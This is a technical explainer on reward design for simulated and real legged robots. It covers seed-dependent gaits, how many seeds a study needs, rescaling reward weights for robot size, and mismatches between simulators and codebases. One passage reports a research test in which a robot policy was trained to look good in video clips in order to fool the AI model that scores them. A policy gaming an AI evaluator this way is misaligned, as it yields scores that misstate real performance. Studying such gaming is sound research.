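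Gaits can diverge even when every policy starts with the same weights. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained policies whose coefficients all started at zero. Their method tries random changes to the policy and moves towards the ones that score better, so the seed affected only those changes and the starting states. They ran 100 seeds with the same settings on each of six standard simulated bodies. Some of the humanoids learned to hop on one leg, while others walked backwards or moved in a swirl. These gaits appeared on seeds where training was slow, but the paper doesn't report how many seeds produced each gait.

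### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

In a typical legged-robot project, the seed determines:

- the initial weights of the policy and the critic
- the exploration noise on every action
- the speed commands, starting poses and random pushes
- the randomised physics, such as friction, mass and motor strength
- the shape of generated terrain
- the way the algorithm shuffles data into mini-batches

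The physics alone can involve many random draws. In *PhoneBot*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a 48 cm humanoid that uses a smartphone as its main computer. In each training episode, they multiply the motors' stiffness by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and the torque limits by one between 0.75 and 1.1. They also randomize the play in the gears and the error in the joint targets.

Programs often draw such numbers in sequence from a shared generator, so adding one more randomised quantity or changing the number of robots shifts the later draws. Seed 1 may therefore give very different draws in two versions of the code. A fixed seed also doesn't keep the effect of chance constant across a sweep of reward weights. The robots make the same movements in the first batch, but the rewards differ, so the first update differs and the runs diverge from there.

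Fixing the seed may not make a run repeatable either. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of a sum can change the answer. In the 32-bit arithmetic that simulators commonly use, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics card adds thousands of numbers in parallel, for example when it averages a gradient, and the order can vary from run to run unless the software enforces a fixed order. Similarly, a solver that adjusts contacts one after another and stops after a fixed number of passes will return slightly different contact forces if it receives the contacts in a different order.

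Such differences start tiny but grow. If a difference in joint angle doubled with every stride, it would grow from one ten-millionth to one-tenth of a radian in 20 strides, or 8 seconds at 0.4 s per stride. The policy then learns from slightly different data. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies these sources of randomness one at a time, since an ordinary comparison of seeds measures only their combined effect.

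Training that relies on outside services adds another source of variation between runs. *PhySA* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated humanoid partly on scores from GPT-4o, an AI model that rates short video clips of the robot. Each request takes one to three seconds, and the simulation advances roughly 2,500 to 7,500 steps in that time. The step at which a new score takes effect therefore depends on network delays, which the seed does not control.

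### Gaits that differed by seed

Learned behaviour seems to depend more on the seed as the body gets more complex. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained three simulated bodies on obstacle courses, with a reward mainly for forward speed. A two-legged walker confined to a plane, with six motorised joints, learned to jump and crouch consistently across seeds. With the same settings throughout, behaviour varied little between seeds for a quadruped with eight motorised joints and a lot for a humanoid with 21.

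Heess and colleagues distinguish two kinds of variation between seeds in the humanoid. Some seeds led to slower learning or lower final performance, which suggests that the run got stuck. Others led to a different way of moving with no loss of performance, a difference you can't see in a plot of returns.

If the reward leaves the gait open, one remedy is to specify more of the gait. Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, argue that a reward should be specific enough to produce the intended gait reliably across seeds and hyperparameters (the settings of the learning algorithm). They say that vaguer rewards, such as "move forward", lead to "massive variance in policy behavior". Their own reward follows a clock, penalising force on a foot while that foot should be swinging and foot speed while it should be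 on the ground. Offsetting the two feet by half a cycle gives a walk or a run, and no offset gives a hop.

They found it straightforward to train single gaits this way on the two-legged robot Cassie. They argue that the method is reliable, but they don't report how many seeds produced the intended gait. A single policy trained on the whole range of two-footed gaits sometimes walked lopsidedly when it should have hopped, until they added more penalties.

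A clock in the reward may not be enough to make every seed learn the same gait. PhoneBot's reward has 27 terms, ten of them about the feet, including a schedule for foot height. Hou and colleagues trained five seeds per method, and without mirrored copies of the training data, some seeds lifted the swinging foot properly and others dragged it. They also saw the robot keep its left foot in front and carry most of its weight on its right leg. The robot is symmetric, so this limp comes from learning, not the hardware.

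Few locomotion papers from 2025 and 2026 report the gait seed by seed. PhoneBot does so in part, as does the sprinting study by Wang and colleagues, which plots hip and arm angles for each of five seeds. The left and right hips matched closely in all five, although the reward had no symmetry term. The arms were less symmetric, and the policies from seeds 2 and 5 swung them much more than the others did. The variation appeared in the arms, which probably matter less for speed, as you would expect if changing the arm swing hardly affects the reward.

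More often, papers that use several seeds report only performance. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) goes further than most by testing three seeds per method on a physical humanoid with added weight on soft ground. For every seed, the policy trained with ordinary randomised physics collapsed and the one trained with the paper's own method tracked 0.4 m/s. The comparison is about speed, so the successful policies could have used different footfalls.

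One policy can also move in several ways. *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model* (2026) trains a simulated baby to roll over, with 18 trained models for a six-month-old body and 36 for a nine-month-old one. Each model ran for 100 test episodes, and individual models used different patterns of support and movement between episodes, apparently depending on the starting position. Although the study covers rolling rather than walking, it suggests that someone who labels each seed's gait from a single test episode could mistake a difference in starting state for a difference between seeds.

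### How many seeds are enough?

The best-known warning about seeds still applies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the Half-Cheetah ten times with TRPO, changing only the seed. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (t-test, t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will look much more different than others, so the example shows that seeds alone can produce such a difference but not how often they do.

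Henderson and colleagues did not set a required number of seeds, but they recommended confidence intervals, significance tests and power analysis, which estimates how many runs are needed to detect a difference of a given size. They also advised showing the learned behaviour, because returns can mislead. A simulated swimmer that curls up and flails earns a return of about 130, which can look like successful learning on a plot.

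In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) use power analysis to choose the number of seeds. They note that every paper in Henderson's survey, including Henderson's own, used five seeds or fewer. A standard rule of thumb is that each algorithm needs about 16 × (s/d)² runs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d between two averages, where s is the standard deviation across seeds. That means about 16 runs each if the difference equals the standard deviation, and 64 if it is half as large.

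Power analysis of this kind compares averages, but finding out which gaits a reward can produce is a simpler problem. If a gait appears in a fraction p of seeds, the probability that it appears in none of n seeds is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of seeds with the gait | Missed by 3 seeds | Missed by 5 | Missed by 10 | Seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
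| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |

With three seeds, a gait that one seed in five produces is more likely to be missed than seen. The same formula also limits how common an unseen gait could be. If all five seeds show the same gait, as they did for the sprinters' legs, another gait could still occur in up to 45 per cent of seeds, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Ten matching seeds lower that limit to 26 per cent.

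These odds also affect weight sweeps. If the weight has no influence on the gait and 20 per cent of runs end in a bound instead of a trot, a sweep of seven weights with one run each will include at least one bound 79 per cent of the time. The engineer may well conclude that the gait switches at that weight. At the same 20 per cent rate, two teams that each train one policy with the same reward will get different gaits 32 per cent of the time.

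### What an average conceals

Suppose eight of ten policies, each trained with a different seed, trot with a return of 83, and the other two bound with a return of 82. The average return is 82.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.4. On a plot of return, the method looks unusually reliable even though it produced two gaits. The two gaits have nearly equal returns, so training with different seeds can produce either one, and the spread in return stays small.

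Averaging measurements of the gait itself can be worse. In the notation used earlier, a trot has phase offsets of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and a pace (0.5, 0, 0.5). If half the seeds trot and half pace, the arithmetic mean is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which none of the robots uses. Mirror-image limps cancel out. If one seed keeps its left foot 5 cm in front and another keeps its right foot 5 cm in front, the average is an even stance.

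Many researchers now report the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results before averaging. This keeps one unusual run from distorting a comparison, but it can also remove a lower-scoring gait that appears in a fifth of the seeds. A count such as "eight trot, two bound" would show that gait, and it needs only a contact diagram from each seed.

### Two claims that rest on repeated runs

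A single run can greatly exaggerate a method's benefit, as happened with PhySA, which adjusts penalty weights during training, alongside the AI-generated scores, to make a humanoid move more smoothly. In the main run, average joint acceleration was 59.5 per cent lower than with the rival method Prompt2Policy (171.4 against 423.8). When Fu, He and colleagues repeated the comparison with three seeds, the reduction was 7.2 per cent and not statistically significant (p = 0.45). They report both figures in the abstract.

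The seed may not explain the whole gap, because the two experiments had different designs. In the main run, each method continued from its own policy, already trained for 10 million steps, through four further phases of 2.5 million steps. The three replications started from scratch. The longer training might have produced a real gain that could not appear in the replications, but we can't tell with only one run per method.

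The replication doesn't show that the effect is zero either. With three pairs of runs, a paired t-test is significant only if the average difference is at least about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the differences. PhySA lowered joint acceleration by 26 per cent against plain PPO, also with three seeds, and that difference was statistically significant. All of these comparisons used joint acceleration, not footfalls, and in the main run the humanoid stayed up for only about two seconds per episode, so the data are weak evidence about its gait.

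The result of a smaller test in the same paper also shrank with more seeds. The researchers rewarded a policy for looking good, with an upright torso and a symmetric arm swing, to see whether it could fool the AI model that scores the clips. With one seed, 37.2 per cent of its clips scored 6 or more out of 10, against 25.8 per cent for PhySA. With three seeds, the figure fell to 28.8 per cent. Results often shrink this way because researchers are more likely to follow up those that happen to look striking.

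Khandelwal and Gupta have the opposite problem, because their repeated runs agree too well. They describe their best result, a speed error of 0.263 m/s, as independently reproduced five times on three graphics cards, but they name only three runs. The first and last of these also have the same total reward, 153.4. When the agent reran an earlier setting, the error was again 0.271.

The paper never mentions a seed, so it gives no evidence that the seed changed between runs. The matching rewards suggest that it didn't. If the total reward varied between seeds with a standard deviation of only 1 per cent, or about 1.5 points, two runs would agree to the first decimal place about 2 per cent of the time. Most likely, the agent ran the same configuration with the same seed on a workstation with four identical graphics cards, and the software behaved deterministically.

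The five identical runs show that a different result on this workstation comes from a change in the settings, not from rounding errors. Khandelwal and Gupta call the repetitions "strong evidence of convergence", but five copies of one run carry no more information about other seeds than one copy does. The small improvement that decided the air-time penalty was therefore probably measured with a single seed.

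## Moving weights to another robot or simulator

An engineer who starts work on a new robot often copies a reward table that produced a good gait on another one. A new policy trained with the copied weights may learn a different gait, whether the robot or only the simulator has changed. Papers tend to use the word "transfer" both for reusing reward weights and for reusing a finished policy, which may not work on a different body or in a different simulator. Either kind of reuse can fail when the other would succeed. For example, a policy that has adapted to one robot's motors may fall over on another robot, even if retraining with the same reward weights would produce the same trot.

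*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes QWM, a system that learns one model of how quadrupeds move and then controls robots it was not trained on. Although the robots can share a controller, each training robot has its own reward weights, taken from Isaac Lab's defaults. The weights differ partly because the robots differ in size.

### How size changes each penalty

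If two robots have the same shape and materials but one has four times the mass, the heavier robot is 4^(1/3) = 1.59 times as long in every direction, because volume grows with the cube of length. Joint torque is force times lever arm. Holding up the heavier body takes four times the force, and the lever arm is 1.59 times as long, so the torque is 6.35 times as large and its square 40 times as large. In general, squared torque grows with mass to the power 8/3. To keep the torque penalty at the same share of the reward, the heavier robot needs a reward weight about 40 times smaller, so −0.0002 becomes −0.000005.

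Without that change, the penalty can outweigh the rest of the reward. At a weight of −0.0002, twelve joints that each exert 10 N·m give the small robot a penalty of 0.24 per step. The same posture gives the large robot a penalty of 9.7, more than four times the 2.25 that the small Unitree quadrupeds can receive for perfect tracking. Standing still doesn't reduce the penalty much, because standing takes torque too.

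A milder mismatch can change the gait. Suppose that joint torque is proportional to the force on the foot. A trot puts half the body's weight W on each of two feet, so the squared forces add up to 2 × (W/2)² = W²/2. A walk with three feet on the ground gives W²/3, a third less. If this reduces the torque penalty by 0.01 per step on the small robot, slightly better tracking by the trot could easily outweigh it. On the large robot, with the same reward weight, the difference is 0.4, and the walk probably earns more reward.

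The other penalties change too. The factors below assume that the large robot moves in a dynamically similar way, with the same joint angles and Froude number. Its speed and stride period then both grow with the square root of leg length.

| Quantity | Grows with mass m as | Factor at four times the mass |
|---|---|---|
| Leg length | m^(1/3) | 1.6 |
| Speed, stride period | m^(1/6) | 1.3 |
| Squared torque | m^(8/3) | 40 |
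| Mechanical power | m^(7/6) | 5.0 |
| Squared vertical speed | m^(1/3) | 1.6 |
| Body tilt | unchanged | 1 |
| Squared roll and pitch rate | m^(−1/3) | 0.63 |
| Squared action change (smooth part) | m^(−1/3) | 0.63 |
| Squared joint acceleration | m^(−2/3) | 0.40 |

Joint torques increase with robot size, while joint accelerations decrease. With the same weights, the torque and acceleration penalties can be about equal on a small quadruped, but on the larger robot the torque penalty is a hundred times the acceleration penalty.

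The same speed command also gives a different Froude number on a robot of a different size. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) lists a shoulder height of 0.55 m for ANYmal, about twice the A1's hip height, so at 1 m/s the A1 has a Froude number of 0.38 and ANYmal 0.19. The gaits in the energy studies fit this difference. The A1 trotted at 0.9 m/s, a Froude number of about 0.3. If the ANYmal-C that Liang and colleagues used is equally tall, it walked at a Froude number of 0.05 (0.5 m/s), used a gait between a walk and a trot at 0.19 (1 m/s), and trotted at 0.74 (2 m/s). Two robots can therefore use different gaits at the same speed even when the weights have carried over well, so a fair comparison uses the same Froude number rather than the same speed.

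Nguyen, Coelho and Kim (2026), in *Draft*, build this kind of scaling into the reward. *Draft* is a tool that generates simulated robots from a short list of dimensions and motor choices. They used it to make three quadrupeds with legs 0.48, 0.74 and 1.30 m long and masses of 33, 110 and 91 kg. They argue that fixed reward terms favour particular robots, so they define s as leg length divided by 0.48 m and scale most terms with it:

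- the width of the speed-tracking kernel is 0.5√s m/s
- the target body height is 0.43s m
- the air-time reward saturates at 0.35√s seconds
- the weight on squared vertical speed is −2/s

Squared vertical speed grows in proportion to leg length, so when leg length is multiplied by s, dividing the term's weight by s keeps the penalty constant. This reward has no torque penalty, which is the term that size affects most.

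All three robots learned to move, with top speeds of 3.63, 4.33 and 2.17 m/s (medians over ten seeds). Nguyen and colleagues measured speed, step height, recovery from pushes and efficiency, but not footfalls. The scaled reward terms worked on legs that differ almost threefold in length, but the paper gives no results for an unscaled reward, so we can't tell whether the scaling was necessary. Scaling may also increase the reward that longer-legged robots get for standing still. The kernel for the longest legs is 0.82 m/s wide, so at a command of 1 m/s a motionless robot gets 0.23 of the tracking reward, against 0.02 for the shortest legs. Scaling the commands by √s as well would remove that difference.

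### What the published tables adjust

Two papers from 2026 train largely the same robots in Isaac Lab and list their reward weights, the QWM paper for flat ground and Sabatini and colleagues for rough ground. The table compares their squared-torque weights, in millionths, with the values that size alone would predict if the Go2's reward weight were right. The robots' masses come from Nguyen and colleagues and from Bjelonic and colleagues, except for the A1's, which is about 12 kg.

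| Robot | Mass | Flat ground | Rough ground | Predicted from the Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree A1 | 12 kg | −200 | −200 | −430 |
| Unitree Go2 | 16 kg | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| ANYmal | 53 kg | −25 | −10 | −8 |
| Unitree B2 | 75 kg | −20 | – | −3 |
| Unitree G1 (humanoid) | 33 kg | – | −0.15 | −29 |

Among the quadrupeds, robot size explains the direction of the differences in torque weight and much of their extent. ANYmal's torque weight on rough ground is close to the prediction. The B2's is a tenth of the Go2's, but the predicted value is about a sixtieth, so a B2 that moved like a scaled-up Go2 would incur six times the Go2's torque penalty. The A1 and the Go2 have the same torque weight, although their difference in mass would justify a factor of two.

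Such predictions are only approximate because real robots aren't scale models of one another. An A1 enlarged to ANYmal's mass would have hips 0.44 m high, but ANYmal's are 0.55 m high. Using the real heights raises the predicted ratio of ANYmal's squared torques to the A1's from about 50 to 80, if both robots bend their legs equally. The ratio falls again if ANYmal walks with straighter knees than the A1, because straighter knees need less torque.

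Size can't explain why the G1's torque weight is about 200 times smaller than predicted. Having two legs doesn't explain it either, because carrying the whole weight on one foot instead of two only doubles the sum of squared forces. The term is too small to matter. If twelve leg joints each exerted 50 N·m, the penalty would be 0.0045 per step, compared with a reward of 3.0 for perfect speed and turning. Sabatini and colleagues' list for the larger H1 humanoid has no torque weight at all. Both humanoids instead have penalties on sliding feet and on joints that stray from the default pose, along with the −200 for falling. Copying the G1's torque weight to a quadruped would in effect remove the torque penalty.

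Other differences have more to do with terrain. The air-time weight for the small Unitree quadrupeds is 0.25 on flat ground and 0.01 on rough ground. For ANYmal it is 0.5 on flat ground and 0.125 on rough ground. The flat-ground tables also include a penalty on body tilt (−2.5 for the small robots, −5 for ANYmal and the B2), which the rough-ground tables for quadrupeds omit. Penalising tilt makes less sense on a slope, where a robot's body has to tilt with the ground.

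Some weights are the same for every robot even though the robots' sizes suggest they should differ. All seven quadrupeds in the flat-ground table have a joint-acceleration weight of −2.5 × 10⁻⁷, although a Go2 scaled up to the B2's mass would accumulate only about a third of the Go2's squared joint acceleration. They also share an action-rate weight of −0.01. Sharing this weight is easier to justify, because the effect of an action on a joint depends on the stiffness of the PD controller, which engineers choose to suit the robot. With Bjelonic and colleagues' stiffness values, moving a joint target by 0.05 rad changes the torque by about 5 per cent of the maximum on the 53 kg ANYmal, and by 3 to 7 per cent on a 4.2 kg robot.

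Isaac Lab's default rewards for Boston Dynamics' Spot use a different set of terms. The largest weight, 10, is on a reward that compares the air and contact times of the feet to produce a trot. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained the smaller Go1 with nearly the same terms. Their weights for the gait reward, speed tracking, turning, air time and torque equal Spot's, but they penalise joint acceleration and foot slip twice as heavily and give foot clearance ten times the weight. They also added heavy penalties for reaching joint limits, because earlier policies had hit those limits for single timesteps. Their policy walked on a real Go1 at up to 2 m/s. This suggests that a gait carries over more easily when the reward specifies the timing of the feet, since timing depends only weakly on mass. But they made several changes and tested only the final set, so it's unknown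 how the Go1 would have moved with Spot's exact weights.

The tables also differ in total reward. Spot earns about 350 per episode and ANYmal-D about 25. If each robot had its own training run, this difference would matter only through the effects of overall reward scale on the algorithm, but QWM trains on all the robots together. It therefore divides each robot's rewards by a running measure of the spread of its returns, which leaves that robot's best gait unchanged. Three variants without this scaling stayed near zero reward for 36 million steps. A fourth, which lacked both the scaling and the description of each robot's body, reached a reward of about 10, so the mismatch in scale can't be the whole reason for the failures.

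### Lengths and wattages inside the terms

Copying the weights isn't enough if the reward terms contain constants that suit one robot. Liang and colleagues found that their energy reward produced usable gaits on ANYmal-C without further penalties, but on the Go1 they also had to penalise limb collisions with the ground, out-of-range joint positions and high-frequency actions. They think this is probably because the Go1 is light relative to its motor power. The robot descriptions in the QWM paper offer some support, since ANYmal-D's available torque relative to body weight is 1.6 standard deviations below the average of the other seven quadrupeds.

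Another possible cause is the form of the energy reward, exp(−power/800), with power in watts. Suppose a wasteful gait uses 500 W on ANYmal-C and an efficient one uses 250 W. The rewards are 0.54 and 0.73, a difference of about 0.20 before multiplying by the energy weight. On a robot with a quarter of the mass and a fifth of the power consumption, the same two gaits use 100 W and 50 W, and the rewards are 0.88 and 0.94, a difference of only 0.06. If Liang and colleagues kept the 800 W constant for the Go1, the energy term had far less influence there at the same reward weight.

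The two robots also had different training setups, so the difference in their bodies may not be the only reason that the energy term fell short. The Go1's policy received the previous 30 timesteps as input but no direct measurement of the body's velocity, and it needed a curriculum that gradually widened the range of speeds.

A height threshold can cause a more drastic failure. PhySA's reward for a simulated humanoid included a bonus for staying upright, which applied when the torso was at least 1.1 m high. Fu, He and colleagues moved the reward to the Unitree G1, which stands 0.793 m tall and could never reach that height. The robot received a penalty of 10 at every step, even when it stood well, which gave it an incentive to fall. The researchers kept the weight and lowered the threshold to 0.769 times the robot's standing height, or 0.61 m, and the bonus then applied on 94.1 per cent of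 steps.

Targets for body height and foot clearance can cause the same problem less obviously. Spot's reward has a foot-clearance target of 0.10 m, which Dowdy and Chagas Vaz lowered to 0.08 m for the Go1. Air-time thresholds vary even more. Isaac Lab's flat-ground reward subtracts 0.5 s from each foot's air time, while Dowdy and Chagas Vaz subtract 0.175 s, so a 0.25 s swing lowers the reward in Isaac Lab but raises it in theirs.

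### The same number in a different formula

Copying weights can also go wrong when the robot and terrain stay the same, because codebases define reward terms differently. The most common case involves the tracking kernel. legged_gym computes exp(−error²/σ), with σ = 0.25 by default. Isaac Lab computes exp(−error²/σ²), calls the parameter "std", and commonly sets it to 0.5. Since 0.5² = 0.25, these settings give the same curve. Entering legged_gym's 0.25 as Isaac Lab's std makes the kernel half as wide, and entering Isaac Lab's 0.5 as legged_gym's σ makes it about 1.4 times as wide. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz use a third form, exp(−|error|).

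| Speed error | Intended curve | 0.25 entered as Isaac Lab's std | 0.5 entered as legged_gym's σ | exp(−\|error\|) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

With the narrow kernel, a robot that is 0.5 m/s too slow earns almost nothing for tracking, so early in training the penalties dominate and the robot has little incentive to start moving. With the wide kernel, standing still at a command of 0.5 m/s earns 0.61 of the reward instead of 0.37, which makes standing more attractive at low speeds. Either mistake is easy to overlook because the robot still trains and the settings file contains a familiar number.

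The unsquared kernel differs most from the usual curve near perfect tracking, where it has a sharp peak and reward falls at a rate of one point per m/s of error. Under the usual curve, a penalty of 0.3 per m/s of speed slows the robot slightly. Under the unsquared kernel, slowing down would lose more reward than it saves in penalty, so the robot does best by matching the command exactly.

Torque weights can mislead in a similar way. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz use a torque weight of −0.0005 and the Unitree tables use −0.0002, but the first multiplies the length of the torque vector and the second multiplies its square. For twelve joints at 10 N·m, that length is about 35, so the first penalty is 0.017 and the second is 0.24, which is 14 times larger. A robot of four times the mass would need a weight 40 times smaller for the squared term but only about 6 times smaller for the unsquared one. Similar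 mismatches arise when one codebase multiplies rewards by the timestep, or divides changes in joint velocity by it, and another doesn't.

### Changing the simulator

Simulators model motors, contacts and friction differently, so the same reward can favour different movements. The clearest test that varied only the motor model comes from Bjelonic and colleagues, who trained three policies for ANYmal with identical rewards and ran each on the real robot. They trained the first with the robot's basic description and no motor model, and the second with a neural network that predicts the motors' behaviour. They trained the third with their own method, which adjusts the simulated joints' inertia, damping, friction and delay until the simulation matches about 20 seconds of recordings of the legs moving in the air.

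The policy trained without a motor model failed within about three seconds, and a crane had to catch the robot. The two trained with motor models walked at about 0.85 m/s on a command of 1 m/s, with similar joint cycles. The same reward weights thus gave much the same motion under two quite different but realistic motor models. The researchers tested only one policy per model, and compared speeds and joint movements but not footfalls. The first policy failed to transfer to hardware, but this doesn't show whether its gait in simulation was different.

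PhySA's authors report a less encouraging result, but it's harder to interpret. Fu, He and colleagues took their humanoid task from MuJoCo to Isaac Lab with the same body and the same task specification. They measured how much PhySA reduced joint acceleration there:

| Setting | Seeds | Change in joint acceleration | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Lab, "direct transfer" | 3 | −2.2% | 0.71 |
| Isaac Lab, smoothness weight × 50 | 5 | −1.0% | 0.91 |
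| Isaac Lab, smoothness weight × 60 | 5 | −1.1% | 0.87 |
| G1, original height threshold | 3 | +3.4% | not significant |
| G1, corrected threshold and tuned settings | 3 | −1.7% | not significant |

With the original weight, the smoothness term contributed only 0.0016 per step in Isaac Lab, too little to influence the gait. Increasing the weight raised this to about 0.09, but the robot didn't move more smoothly. Fu, He and colleagues describe transferring the policy, but a reward weight has no effect on a finished policy, so the runs with larger weights must involve new training. The row they call direct transfer could come from testing a finished policy or from new training.

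They conclude that the gain doesn't carry over. However, it wasn't reliable in MuJoCo either, where the advantage over Prompt2Policy was 7.2 per cent across three seeds and not significant. If an effect is absent or small in the original simulator, its absence in another is only weak evidence that the weights fail to transfer. PhySA's 26 per cent advantage over plain PPO did hold up across three seeds, so repeating that comparison in Isaac Lab with more seeds would be a better test.

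To find the cause of the gap, Fu, He and colleagues retrained the policy in MuJoCo with a physics step of 1/60 s, over three seeds. Joint acceleration rose nearly fivefold. They explain that MuJoCo normally divides each 0.015 s step into five substeps, which smooth out the force spikes when a foot lands, while a single coarse step doesn't. They state that the policy made the same number of decisions per second in both conditions.

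The experiment must have changed the control step as well as the physics step. An episode of 123.5 steps lasts about 1.9 s, which confirms that the policy normally acts every 0.015 s. A physics step of 1/60 s (0.0167 s) is longer than that, and a policy can't act more often than the physics advances. If the simulator took one physics step per decision, the control step grew by about a tenth and the control rate fell from 67 to 60 Hz. If it kept five, the control step grew more than fivefold and the rate fell to 12 Hz, which is very slow for balancing a humanoid.

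Because the change in timestep is so large, we can also learn less from it about ordinary moves between simulators. The physics step grows 5.6-fold, from 0.003 to 0.0167 s, while the legged-robot projects described so far mostly use steps of 0.002 to 0.005 s. The reported figure is also the policy's own joint acceleration, which shows that motion gets rougher with a coarse step, but not whether PhySA loses its advantage over a baseline trained with the same step. Running Isaac Lab with MuJoCo's physics step, which the researchers suggest for future work, would be a more direct test.

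The G1 test changed the simulator and the robot together, so it can't separate their effects. After correcting the height threshold, Fu, He and colleagues tried 38 training settings, varying the weight of the smoothness term, the entropy coefficient and the number of steps between updates, among other things. The best setting reduced joint acceleration by 4.8 per cent. Their table gives p = 0.04 for this reduction, but their text calls it non-significant. The text's description is more reliable, because if 38 independent settings all had no effect, there would be an 86 per cent chance that at least one had p below 0.05. Halving or doubling the smoothness weight made a difference of at most 3.1 per cent.

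### Weights that carried over

There is also evidence that one set of weights can serve several robots. *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies* (2025) uses a single reward table for all its policies and attributes their similar gait pattern to it. That remark is about policies that share a reward, so it doesn't establish that small and large robots move alike. The table's torque weight is −0.00003, against tracking weights of 3.0 and 1.5. If the term squares the torque, twelve joints at 10 N·m incur a penalty of 0.036 per step, which is under 1 per cent of the tracking reward. For a scaled-up robot with four times the mass, the penalty is 1.5, or about a third of the tracking reward. The torque term hardly affects small robots but matters more for large ones, so a shared table could still produce different gaits in the two.

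Using physical units is a more principled way to reuse weights. Bjelonic and colleagues use only four reward terms, one for speed and turning and one each for energy, collisions and foot speed at touchdown. The energy term estimates the power the robot uses and loses, in watts. It is the sum of the heat produced in the motor windings, the mechanical power and the power used to lift the body. They calculate the heat from each motor's resistance, gear ratio and torque constant. They divide the total by 1 + v², where v is the commanded speed, because losses grow with speed.

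They list the weights for three quadrupeds:

| | Tytan | ANYmal | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 52.3 kg | 52.8 kg | 4.2 kg |
| Speed and turning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Energy | −0.00016 | −0.00016 | −0.00128 |
| Collisions | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Touchdown speed | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Tytan and ANYmal use all the same reward weights although their drives are very different. Tytan's hip motors have a gear ratio of only 5.6, and its knees use a ball screw with a variable ratio, while ANYmal has springs in series with high-ratio gears. A squared-torque penalty would penalize 10 N·m equally in both robots, but the heat that torque produces depends on the motor and the gearing. The energy term accounts for this difference, so its weight can stay the same. However, the two robots have nearly the same mass, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of size.

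ANYmal is 12.6 times as heavy as Minimal, so at the same cost of transport it should need 13 times the power at the same speed, or 19 times at the same Froude number. Bjelonic and colleagues made the energy weight 8 times smaller for ANYmal than for Minimal, which is within a factor of about two of those ratios. A squared-torque weight would have to be about 850 times smaller. Penalising power instead of squared torque therefore greatly reduces the adjustment for size but doesn't remove it. Penalising cost of transport would remove most of the rest.

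Another advantage is that an engineer can estimate the penalty before training. On a 400 m running track, ANYmal had a cost of transport of 0.53 at 0.85 m/s, which is about 230 W. At a command of 1 m/s, the energy penalty is then roughly 230 × 0.5 × 0.00016 = 0.018 per step, or about 5 per cent of the 0.4 reward available for perfect speed and turning. The energy term had a similar share in the A1's walk.

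The same weights don't guarantee the same gait. ANYmal learned to walk with straighter knees, which reduces the torque needed to hold up the body. Tytan can't fully straighten its knees, and although it has more efficient drives and lighter legs, it used only about 11 per cent less energy for locomotion per unit of weight and distance than ANYmal. Bjelonic and colleagues argue that the simulator also helped ANYmal straighten its knees, because its accurate joint model let them train without randomising the dynamics. ANYmal's total cost of transport was 1.27, 32 per cent below the 1.86 of an older ANYmal with an earlier controller. The robot, controller and reward all differed, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the simulator. Training with the same four weights and randomised dynamics would show whether the knees bend again.

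## Methods that make the gait depend less on the weights

Several training methods reduce how much the gait depends on the weights, so a new robot or simulator needs less retuning. A designer can reward progress towards a good posture instead of the posture itself, specify the intended gait in the reward, or replace penalty weights with limits. These methods remove some sensitive parameters, but most add others, such as a stepping frequency or an adaptation rate.

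### Rewarding progress instead of posture

An ordinary posture term adds to the reward at every step the robot spends upright, so a large weight can make a stiff gait more rewarding than a faster one. Potential-based shaping rewards changes in posture instead. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which is higher in better states, and at each step adds

F = γ Φ(s_next) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this term leaves the best policy unchanged. The discounted sum of F over T steps is

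[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In a long episode γ^T is almost zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀), and that depends only on the starting pose. Every gait's return therefore shifts by the same amount. If the designer makes Φ a hundred times larger, the shift is a hundred times larger and the ranking of the gaits stays the same. (If the robot falls after one second at 100 decisions a second, γ^T is still 0.37. Setting Φ to zero at the fall removes this remainder.)

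Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, compared ordinary and potential-based reward terms on a simulated running humanoid with ten active leg joints. They tuned eight baseline terms (two for speed and turning, and six penalties) and then kept them fixed. They added three terms, for an upright body, body height and leg alignment, in either ordinary or potential-based form, and trained each version ten times.

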